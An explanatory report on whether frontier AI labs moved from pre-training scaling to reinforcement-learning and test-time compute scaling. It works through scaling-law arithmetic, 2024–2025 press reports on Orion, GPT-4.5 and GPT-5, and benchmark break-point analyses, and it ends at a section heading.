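# The shift from pre-training scaling to test-time compute scaling at frontier AI labs: when it happened and whether it lasts

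## What do pre-training scaling and test-time compute scaling mean?

Pre-training scaling means improving a language model by making it larger and training it on more text, which takes more computing power ("compute"). Test-time compute scaling means improving a model's answers by spending more compute each time someone uses it, usually by letting the model write out long reasoning before it answers. From 2020 to 2024, leading AI companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic relied mostly on pre-training scaling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, attributes capability gains since January 2025 increasingly to later stages of training and to extra compute at the time of use, and less to model size alone.

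Many observers concluded that pre-training had reached a plateau. "Plateau" can refer to several different claims, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers make and measure models.

### From raw text to an answer

Companies publish little about how they build their strongest models, so the clearest example comes from a smaller one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output.

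Training a language model begins with pre-training. Software cuts a very large body of text and code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Pre-training Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and another 35 days on 1,024. In two short stages that followed, the model kept predicting tokens, first on selected material rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, then on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

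Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days, compared with 47 for everything before it. The developers trained the model to imitate example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for answers that pass a check.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical set-up for mathematics. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and each correct solution earns a reward. The algorithm subtracts the average of the 16 rewards from each reward, then adjusts the parameters to make above-average solutions more probable and below-average ones less probable. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so this kind of reinforcement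 learning needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly describes pre-training as giving the model knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it. A reasoning model is one that has learned through this kind of reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

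Inference is the ordinary use of the finished model, whose parameters no longer change. The model reads a prompt and writes its reply one token at a time, and each token takes compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual estimates: about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in training, and about two in use. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that makes 420 billion operations per training token and 140 billion per token of a reply. A lab pays for training once but pays for inference with every reply, and a chain of thought of 30,000 tokens costs roughly thirty times as much as a reply of 1,000.

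### The loss

Developers judge pre-training by a single number, the loss. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model assigns a probability to each token based on the ones before it, such as "chocolate" after "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If the model gave "really" a probability of 4%, "like" 30% and "chocolate" 5% (invented numbers), the negative logarithms would be 3.22, 1.20 and 3.00, and the loss would be 2.47. A better model that gave "chocolate" 10% would have a loss of 2.24. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. They measure it on held-out data, meaning text or code kept out of training.

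A lower loss is better, but the loss cannot reach zero. People like many things, and no amount of training can let a model predict with certainty which one the speaker will name. Every body of text therefore has a minimum loss, called the irreducible loss, which differs from one body of text to another. For the same reason, losses on different data are not comparable. The losses that OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 are below 1, but they were measured on the company's own codebase, not on general text. OpenAI also admits there that it does not know the irreducible loss for that data.

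### What the scaling law predicts

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power law as model size, data or compute grows. With ample data, doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. The trend held over more than six orders of magnitude, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with an explicit floor. Their fitting method is still in wide use, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). The formula is

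L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor. The term A/N^a is the penalty for a model of limited size, which cannot represent every pattern in the text. The term B/D^b is the penalty for limited training: the model has seen only so many tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

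The practical question was how to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher.

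For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. The data term for its 1.4 trillion tokens is 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of 1.937. Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, allows 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The size term then falls to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118, which lowers the loss to 1.865. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.814. The first tenfold increase reduces the loss by 0.072 and the second by 0.051, and a third would reduce it by 0.036. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by about 70% as much.

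The published constants have a known fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the constants fitted them badly. Rounding was partly to blame, and so was an optimisation program that had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The same calculation with both sets of constants gives:

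| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

The gains shrink in both columns. The law predicts that each tenfold increase in compute will bring a smaller improvement than the one before, so a smaller improvement does not show that the law has failed. It would have failed if the loss were clearly above the curve.

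It is harder to estimate how much improvement remains. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the floor under the published constants and 0.16 above it under the corrected ones. The two estimates of the floor differ by 0.13, about as much as the loss would fall with a hundredfold increase in compute. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their estimate of the floor. That is more than half of the 0.05 by which the loss would fall, under their constants, with ten times Chinchilla's compute. A claim that pre-training is near its limit therefore needs a better estimate of the floor than these fits provide, and one made for the data in question.

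The constants can also change, because they describe one way of training on one body of text. Better methods lower the curve, so a lab can reduce its loss without buying more chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 22 months. Researchers account for such gains with "effective compute", the compute that an older method would have needed for the same result.

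### Two kinds of scaling under one name

People commonly use "test-time scaling" to cover both RL scaling and longer reasoning when the model is used. RL scaling means spending more compute on reinforcement learning, which is part of training, so the lab pays for it once. The lab or its customer pays for longer reasoning with every answer. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, contains a chart for each. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rises with the compute spent on reinforcement learning in one chart and with the compute spent at test time in the other.

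The same announcement has an example of increasing test-time compute while the model's parameters stay the same. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 competition. It solved 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, and 93% when it made 1,000 attempts and a separate scoring function chose among them.

In practice the two kinds of scaling depend on each other, because reinforcement learning (RL) makes long reasoning productive. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that RL brought the first reasoning models a modest improvement at a fixed length of reasoning, and that the larger benefit was enabling them to make good use of chains of thought about thirty times longer. How much RL contributes by itself remains in dispute. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the returns to RL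 scaling might be higher than Ord estimates.

Training and inference are also hard to tell apart at the hardware level. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, splits reinforcement learning into two workloads. A generator writes the attempts, which is technically inference, and a trainer updates the parameters. A processor producing text may therefore be serving a customer or helping to train the next model. For accounting purposes, the work counts as training if it results in a changed model.

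RL scaling has a curve of its own, and the shape differs from that of pre-training. Khatri and colleagues measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves, its pass rate, as RL compute grows. They fitted an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

Here C is the RL compute so far, R₀ the pass rate at the start, R_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and k the steepness. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten somewhere. A fit to the first 50,000 processor-hours of their longest run closely predicted the next 50,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the curve usually flattens only beyond the compute that most RL runs reach, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute also fits the earlier part well. It found that extrapolating to about twice the compute was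 highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. These tests cover a much smaller range than the six orders of magnitude behind the pre-training laws.

Reinforcement learning (RL) also used little compute at first. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training. At that ratio, a lab can multiply its RL compute by ten and increase its total training compute by only about a third.

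### Five things a plateau can mean

Ord wrote in October 2025 that pre-training scaling had stalled. Raschka wrote in November 2026 that pre-training was not plateauing and had merely been boring, while reinforcement learning got most of the attention. New evidence appeared in between, but the disagreement is also partly about wording. At least five different situations could look like a plateau to outsiders.

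The loss could depart from the scaling law, so that a lab trains a larger model and measures a loss well above the one it projected from smaller models. Small deviations have been seen before. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curvature in the relation between compute and the best achievable loss, which makes projections from very small models differ from projections from larger ones. Outsiders can rarely check for a departure because they need to know each model's training compute as well as its loss. Raschka is pleased with OpenAI's figures but still wants to see them plotted against training compute.

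The loss could also keep falling without the skills people care about improving. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found that task performance followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more encouraging result, that the loss does track capability, even across different model designs, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. This condition is hard to meet because labs change their data from one model to the next. According to OpenAI, chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capability without changing the loss. The company also expects small reductions in loss near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If so, the shrinking steps in the table above would be a poor guide to usefulness, but OpenAI gives no measurement of that relation.

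A lab may also stop enlarging its models, even if the scaling law holds perfectly, because compute is more useful in reinforcement learning, in longer reasoning or in making the model cheaper to run. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for that purpose. Recent production systems use hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). The extra tokens let a smaller model nearly match a larger one. Under the corrected constants, a balanced model trained with ten times Chinchilla's compute has 221 billion parameters and reaches a loss of 1.92. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute, on 14 trillion tokens, reaches 1.93 and needs about a third as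 much compute to generate each token. This smaller model has as many parameters as Chinchilla, so parameter count alone doesn't reveal the improvement.

In a shortage, by contrast, a larger run would be worth the cost, but the lab cannot get the data, the chips or the money. Hoffmann and colleagues' result made data a tighter constraint. Under their recipe, a hundredfold increase in compute takes ten times as many tokens, compared with about 3.5 times as many under Kaplan and colleagues' recipe. If usable text ran out at 14 trillion tokens, then on the published constants the data term would stay at 0.086 however large the model became, and the loss could never fall below 1.78. A plot of loss against compute would flatten as if the scaling law had failed, although the formula predicts the flattening. Money is also a constraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing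 a leading system from scratch already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and each row of the table uses ten times the compute of the row before.

Training runs can also go wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly chosen learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the parameter adjustments shrink during a run, visibly worsens the final loss. In the RL experiments of Khatri and colleagues, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Without that change, researchers would have taken 0.52 for the method's limit. Mistakes can also be shared across the field. Until 2022, most developers of large models trained on about 300 billion tokens and got worse models than the same compute could have produced. One lab's disappointing model is therefore weak evidence about pre-training in general, unless other labs try something similar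 and get the same result.

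## What signs showed that the labs were changing course?

OpenAI gave the first public sign in September 2024, when it released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. The charts in its announcement are strong evidence that OpenAI had found a second way to improve its models. They don't show whether the old way had stopped working, since a lab would adopt a cheap new method even if larger pre-training runs still improved its models. OpenAI also planned to use both methods. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) reported that the company planned to apply the new training to more and bigger base models. Kevin Weil, its chief product officer, promised better base models as well as more inference compute, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024). But the emphasis was shifting, and in early November the chief executive,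 Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would focus on o1 and its successors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder predicts a new AI age of discovery*.

### The reports of November 2024

Signs of trouble with pre-training itself came two months later, mostly from anonymous sources. On 9 November the technology news site The Information published an article about Orion, OpenAI's internal name for its next large language model. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes the article's main findings. In May, while Orion was still in training, Altman had told staff he expected it to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Employees who later used or tested it found a much smaller gain than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One said it handled language better but might not outperform earlier models at coding.

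The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is a high standard for judging Orion. Each earlier GPT model used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, according to the newsletter Transformer. Outside estimates of Orion's compute are closer to ten times GPT-4's, so staff should have expected a smaller jump even if the scaling law held exactly.

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news round-up, reports that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. The same caution applies here, because the rest of the training only increased the number of tokens fourfold, and under the scaling law that yields little improvement. Altman's forecast is stronger evidence, because he presumably knew what his researchers had projected. Neither he nor OpenAI published the projection.

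OpenAI's researchers partly blamed a shortage of good training text for the small gains, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. The company set up a "Foundations Team" under Nick Ryder to deal with the problem. It had also trained Orion partly on synthetic data, in this case text generated by GPT-4 and o1. One employee warned that this could make the new model resemble the old ones.

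Hu and Tong of Reuters followed with a report on 11 November. Three unnamed people told them of delays and disappointing results at major labs that were trying to outperform GPT-4. Their article also lists more ordinary obstacles: hardware failed during very large runs, researchers could wait months to learn how good a model was, and power was short. Five people said that researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI were developing their own versions of o1's technique. Their account is the best evidence from 2024 that labs other than OpenAI were also changing course.

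Two days later, Bloomberg reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's expectations, particularly in coding, according to MacRumors' *AI Companies Reportedly Struggling to Improve Latest Models* (2024). In passages quoted by Platformer, three people told Bloomberg that the next version of Google's Gemini was not meeting internal expectations, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had fallen behind schedule on Claude 3.5 Opus, its largest planned model. A Google employee separately told The Information that Gemini was no longer improving as fast as in the previous year.

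Similar trouble at three labs is stronger evidence than one lab's bad model, but the evidence is thinner than the number of articles suggests. The Information and Bloomberg both covered Orion, and the same employees may have spoken to both. The account of Google relies on perhaps four people. The firmest fact about Anthropic is that it missed a date, although *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* also cites insiders who thought Opus was too weak for its size and cost. None of the articles gives a loss, a compute figure or a benchmark score for any of these models.

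The narrowing gap between models was a weak sign. Open models had caught up with expensive proprietary ones over 18 months, and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had converged since 2023. The Decoder argued that this would be unlikely if the large companies could still turn their investment into better models. But scores also converge when the best models approach the maximum score on a test, and rivals can catch up by copying methods.

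### Sutskever's claim and the replies

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, was the only named source in these reports to claim a plateau. He told Hu and Tong that the results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued, but he gave no figures. His remark carried weight because he had been an early advocate of that approach. However, he had left OpenAI in May 2024, when Orion was still in training, and may never have seen the finished model. He also had a commercial interest in the claim, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, was working on an alternative to scaling up pre-training.

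Altman replied on 14 November with the post "there is no wall" (O'Toole, 2024, *AI Quotation of the Year*). OpenAI had declined to comment to Reuters. Platformer observed that the post seemed to deny what the reports implied more than any specific claim they made.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that week that scaling would probably continue, though he admitted that he had only past experience to go on (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said the labs might run out of data, but he would bet against it because they could generate synthetic data or train reasoning models. He also recalled earlier cases in which training seemed to level off until researchers fixed a numerical fault, but said he had seen no evidence of such a plateau so far.

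Altman and Amodei both had money at stake, and Platformer notes that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time. Yet their replies fit the reports better than the headlines suggested. They were defending AI progress as a whole, while Sutskever was talking about one stage of training. Amodei had named reasoning models as one way around a shortage of data, so a lab that moved its effort from larger base models to RL would be doing what he described. He had also predicted that post-training could soon use more compute than pre-training, according to *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

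Sutskever spoke again on 13 December, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in Vancouver (Reuters, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, 2024). He said pre-training as we know it would "unquestionably end" because compute was growing while data was not: "we have but one internet". Low (2024), reposting an account from The Verge, adds that Sutskever believed existing data could still take AI further.

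The two statements make different claims, though people often cite them together. In November he described results that labs had already obtained. In December he predicted a shortage that would eventually force a change of method, and anyone can check that argument without access to a lab. Neither statement dates the shift precisely. He told Hu and Tong that the 2010s had been the age of scaling, but a year later he placed that age between 2020 and 2025, give or take a few years, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

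### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, but only as a "research preview" to learn more about its strengths and limitations. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) described it as OpenAI's first major move in some time to improve its AI by scaling up pre-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the safety document for the launch, calls it the company's largest and most knowledgeable model yet. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* describes pre-training and reasoning as two complementary ways to advance AI, and places GPT-4.5 on the pre-training side.

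OpenAI did not publish the number of parameters or the training compute. The online essay *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* puts the compute at nearly ten times GPT-4's. A commenter on the essay used the hardware of the time to estimate a total of roughly 3 × 10^26 operations. The estimate assumes that OpenAI used 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for three months (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed.

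The price also suggested that the model was very large. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 30 and 15 times its prices for GPT-4o, the model it then offered for general use.

GPT-4.5 was more accurate on factual questions than its predecessors but solved fewer hard problems than the reasoning models, according to scores in Data Phoenix's *OpenAI releases the long-awaited GPT-4.5 Orion, its last non-chain-of-thought model*. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly. Its rate of false answers was 37.1%, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4o, 44% for o1 and 80.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GPT-4.5 solved 38% and GPT-4o 30.7%, but o3-mini solved 61% at its high setting.

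OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as a success. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told Big Technology that the model was proof that the company could continue to scale. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, he said that the model matched what one would expect from its name, and attributed the long gap since GPT-4 to the company's focus on reasoning. If he meant that the loss fell as projected, he was denying that scaling had plateaued in the most serious sense. He gave no numbers, and he was speaking for the company selling the model.

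*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* notes that within months OpenAI announced it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The withdrawal suggests that OpenAI had better uses for the chips that ran GPT-4.5, but it doesn't show how far the model's loss had fallen.

The more pessimistic of two explanations for the disappointment is that the extra pre-training did little to improve GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and regarded this as a disaster. Amodei had put Sonnet's score on SWE-bench at about 50% in his interview with Lex Fridman, though the two companies may have run the test differently. The comparison with Sonnet is more damaging than the one with o3-mini because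 Sonnet, like GPT-4.5, answered without long reasoning.

The other explanation is that GPT-4.5 was a strong base model that OpenAI never finished. According to the system card, OpenAI post-trained it with methods similar to those it used for GPT-4o. The model learned to imitate example answers and then went through reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* confirms that OpenAI had not trained it to reason, and mentions a hint that the company might later build a reasoning model on it. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, finds GPT-4.5 substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects. It suggests that OpenAI did little effective RL on the model because RL is inconvenient at that size.

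RL requires many attempts, and a larger model makes each one more expensive to run. Memory was also a problem. The commenter on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that a model trained with this much compute might have about seven trillion parameters, which would take up seven terabytes at one byte each. The eight-chip servers available until shortly before then held 1.5 terabytes each, so such a model would have to be spread over several of them. Newer racks with 13.7 terabytes were only starting to arrive in large numbers.

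A fair test would apply the same reasoning training to GPT-4.5 and a smaller base model, then compare the results. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 without a reasoning version, so its scores can't show how much a larger base model adds after such training. GPT-4.5 did beat GPT-4o, which also lacked reasoning training, on both knowledge and code. Sonnet's lead over GPT-4.5 in coding shows that size was not the main limit on GPT-4.5's coding ability. It doesn't show that size was useless, since Anthropic may have had better data or used more RL for software work. Redwood Research leaves the question open but concludes that extra compute produced larger gains in RL than in pre-training at that point.

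The same commenter thinks GPT-4.5 is very impressive compared with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It looked poor beside models from 2024, but some of those may have used about four times GPT-4's compute, leaving GPT-4.5 with only about three times as much compute as they had. The commenter expects training systems by 2028 to 2030 to offer at least 120 times the compute of GPT-4.5, and considers a threefold increase a poor guide to what an increase that large would do.

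### GPT-5

OpenAI gave a more direct sign when it reported using ten times as much RL compute for o3, its next large reasoning model, as for o1. Redwood Research takes this figure from a chart in OpenAI's launch video. It guesses that o3's base model was GPT-4.1, and that GPT-4.1 was not much better than o1's base model. If so, RL accounts for most of the improvement from o1 to o3. Redwood Research also guesses that o3's RL run used about as much compute as GPT-4's entire pre-training. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used less than 4% as much compute as its pre-training.

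GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each earlier GPT version had used a much larger training run than the one before, and continuing that trend would have required about 10^27 operations for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 instead used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer.

The estimate comes from outside OpenAI, which has not published the number of parameters or training tokens for GPT-5. The calculation needs both. Outsiders can get some idea of a model's size from its speed. Redwood Research timed GPT-4.5 at about half the speed of xAI's Grok 3 and inferred that GPT-4.5 used more than twice as many parameters for each token. Outsiders can't infer the amount of training data this way. If each number could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the compute estimate could be off by a factor of four.

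Transformer reports Epoch AI's comparison without a compute figure for GPT-5 or a margin of error, so it is best read as a claim about which model used more compute, not how much more. According to the newsletter, You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10^27 operations would have tied up at least 200,000 of them for about three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments, so You thinks such a run would have been irresponsible. These estimates make it very unlikely that GPT-5 kept to the old trend, but they do not by themselves show that it used less compute than GPT-4.5, which had used far less than 10^27 operations.

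### Plateau or delay?

Many of these signs would also have appeared if the labs had only postponed larger runs. Transformer argues that they did, because they needed time to build data centres that could handle the next step, and reasoning offered similar gains in the meantime for much less money. Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI, also wrote that pre-training was not dead and that its turn would come again once the easy gains in reasoning ran out. The table compares each sign with this account and with the five meanings of a plateau.

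| Sign | Who stands behind it | Meaning it fits best | Would a delay also produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Compute is more useful elsewhere | Yes |
| Orion below expectations | Unnamed staff | Any of the five | No, because the run was finished |
| Gemini below expectations | Unnamed staff | Any of the five | No, if the reports are accurate |
| Claude 3.5 Opus late | Press reports | Any of the five | Yes |
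| Sutskever in November 2024 | A named expert, without figures | Loss above the law, or skills not improving | No |
| Sutskever in December 2024 | The same expert, with an argument | Shortage of data | Yes, if labs find new data |
| GPT-4.5's scores | OpenAI | Skills lagging behind loss, or compute more useful elsewhere | Partly, because OpenAI had put off its reasoning training |
| GPT-4.5's withdrawal | OpenAI | Compute is more useful elsewhere | Yes |
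| GPT-5's smaller pre-training | Outside estimate | Compute is more useful elsewhere, or shortage of chips | Yes |

The claim that compute had become more useful elsewhere has the most and strongest evidence, largely from what OpenAI released, withdrew and said about its own spending. Almost no evidence supports the claim that the loss was higher than the scaling law predicted. No lab published a loss for the disappointing models, and Chen's statement is evidence against it.

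The absence of a product is especially poor evidence, because the product may simply be delayed. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus argued in February 2025 that the clearest proof was that GPT-5 had not launched, even though OpenAI had every reason to build it and ample money. When GPT-5 did appear, it came from a smaller training run than the one he had in mind, so it could not show what a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have achieved.

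A chip shortage can explain why a lab delayed a larger training run, but not why Orion, once completed, was weaker than Altman expected. The cause must have been something else, whether poor data, a fault in training, weak post-training or an unrealistic forecast.

Among other labs, xAI comes closest to a similar result, which would strengthen the pessimistic reading. Redwood Research lists Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 as the two largest pre-training runs it knew of in May 2025, and finds neither much better than models trained with far less compute. xAI then pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. However, Grok 3 seems to have been a small model for the compute used to train it, which gives up part of the gain from scale. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for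 Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to force a result with money, while better algorithms are harder to come by. Grok's results may therefore reflect xAI's methods as much as the limits of pre-training.

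## When does the shift show up in measurements?

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Measurements of the shift give other dates, ranging from April 2024 to 2026. They use capability scores to show when AI progress changed pace and training budgets to show when labs moved their compute.

### A break in April 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. On its scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%.

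To find the break, the analysts took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. They then fitted two straight lines that meet at the break:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the release date and T is the date of the break. The last term is zero before T, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. For each T, least squares gives the values of a, b and c with the smallest total squared error. The analysts tried 5,000 dates for T, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest error.

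Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because setting c to zero turns them into a single line. So the analysts used two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit scored better on both, and one implied odds of about 6 to 1 in its favour. The analysts also repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, and the two-line fit scored better in 90% of them on one criterion and about 80% on the other. An acceleration is therefore likely but not certain. They did not test a curve that steepens smoothly, which would have no break date.

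The date of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. The 90% interval for the date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and the interval for the size of the acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

### Why April is awkward for o1

That interval ends more than three weeks before o1-preview came out. A model can't raise the best published score before its release, so if the date is right, something else started the acceleration.

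But the date may be too early, because the method requires the two lines to meet. In an update with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models and allowed a jump between them. On the day of o1-preview's release in September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. If extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024. A method that allows no jump will therefore tend to put the break months before o1-preview's release, even if reasoning models caused the whole change.

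The original analysis may also misdate one model's score. It lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with 132.3 points and a May 2024 release date, but the later data list two versions, one from May with 127.2 points and one from September with 132.7. The original analysis seems to have combined the September score with the May date, which would make the acceleration appear to start earlier.

But non-reasoning models also began to improve faster that spring. In the later data, their best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Between then and GPT-4.5, less than 11 months later, it rose by 10 points. Some of the difference may be noise, because the scores have wide margins of error (120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4). Part of the acceleration may also be a recovery from the slow year after GPT-4.

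Another measure supports an early start. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In the METR results that Epoch AI used, the best time horizon was about 9 minutes until Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 19 in June 2024. Three months later o1-preview reached 22 minutes, and in October a new version of Sonnet, still without long reasoning, reached 30. The margins of error overlap, but most of the jump seems to have come before o1-preview.

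A much larger pre-training run doesn't explain Sonnet's result either, because Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.7 × 10^25 operations, only about 30% more than its estimate for GPT-4. Better data or reinforcement learning (RL) on coding tasks could explain the result, but we can't tell which from the compute estimates. Some of the acceleration therefore probably began before test-time compute scaling and did not depend on larger pre-training runs.

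### A break in October 2024

Epoch AI also looked for a break in METR's time horizons and found that they grew about 40% faster after October 2024. That date fits o1 much better, since o1-preview came out the month before.

The size of the acceleration depends on which tasks METR includes. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. For models released since 2024, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line through the estimates steeper. METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

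Even so, the difference from the longer trend is large. Over the whole period since 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, which means it grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. Doubling every 89 days would make it grow by a factor of about 17 a year. METR began that calculation at the start of 2024, so the result supports an acceleration but doesn't show when it started.

### The case for crediting reasoning models

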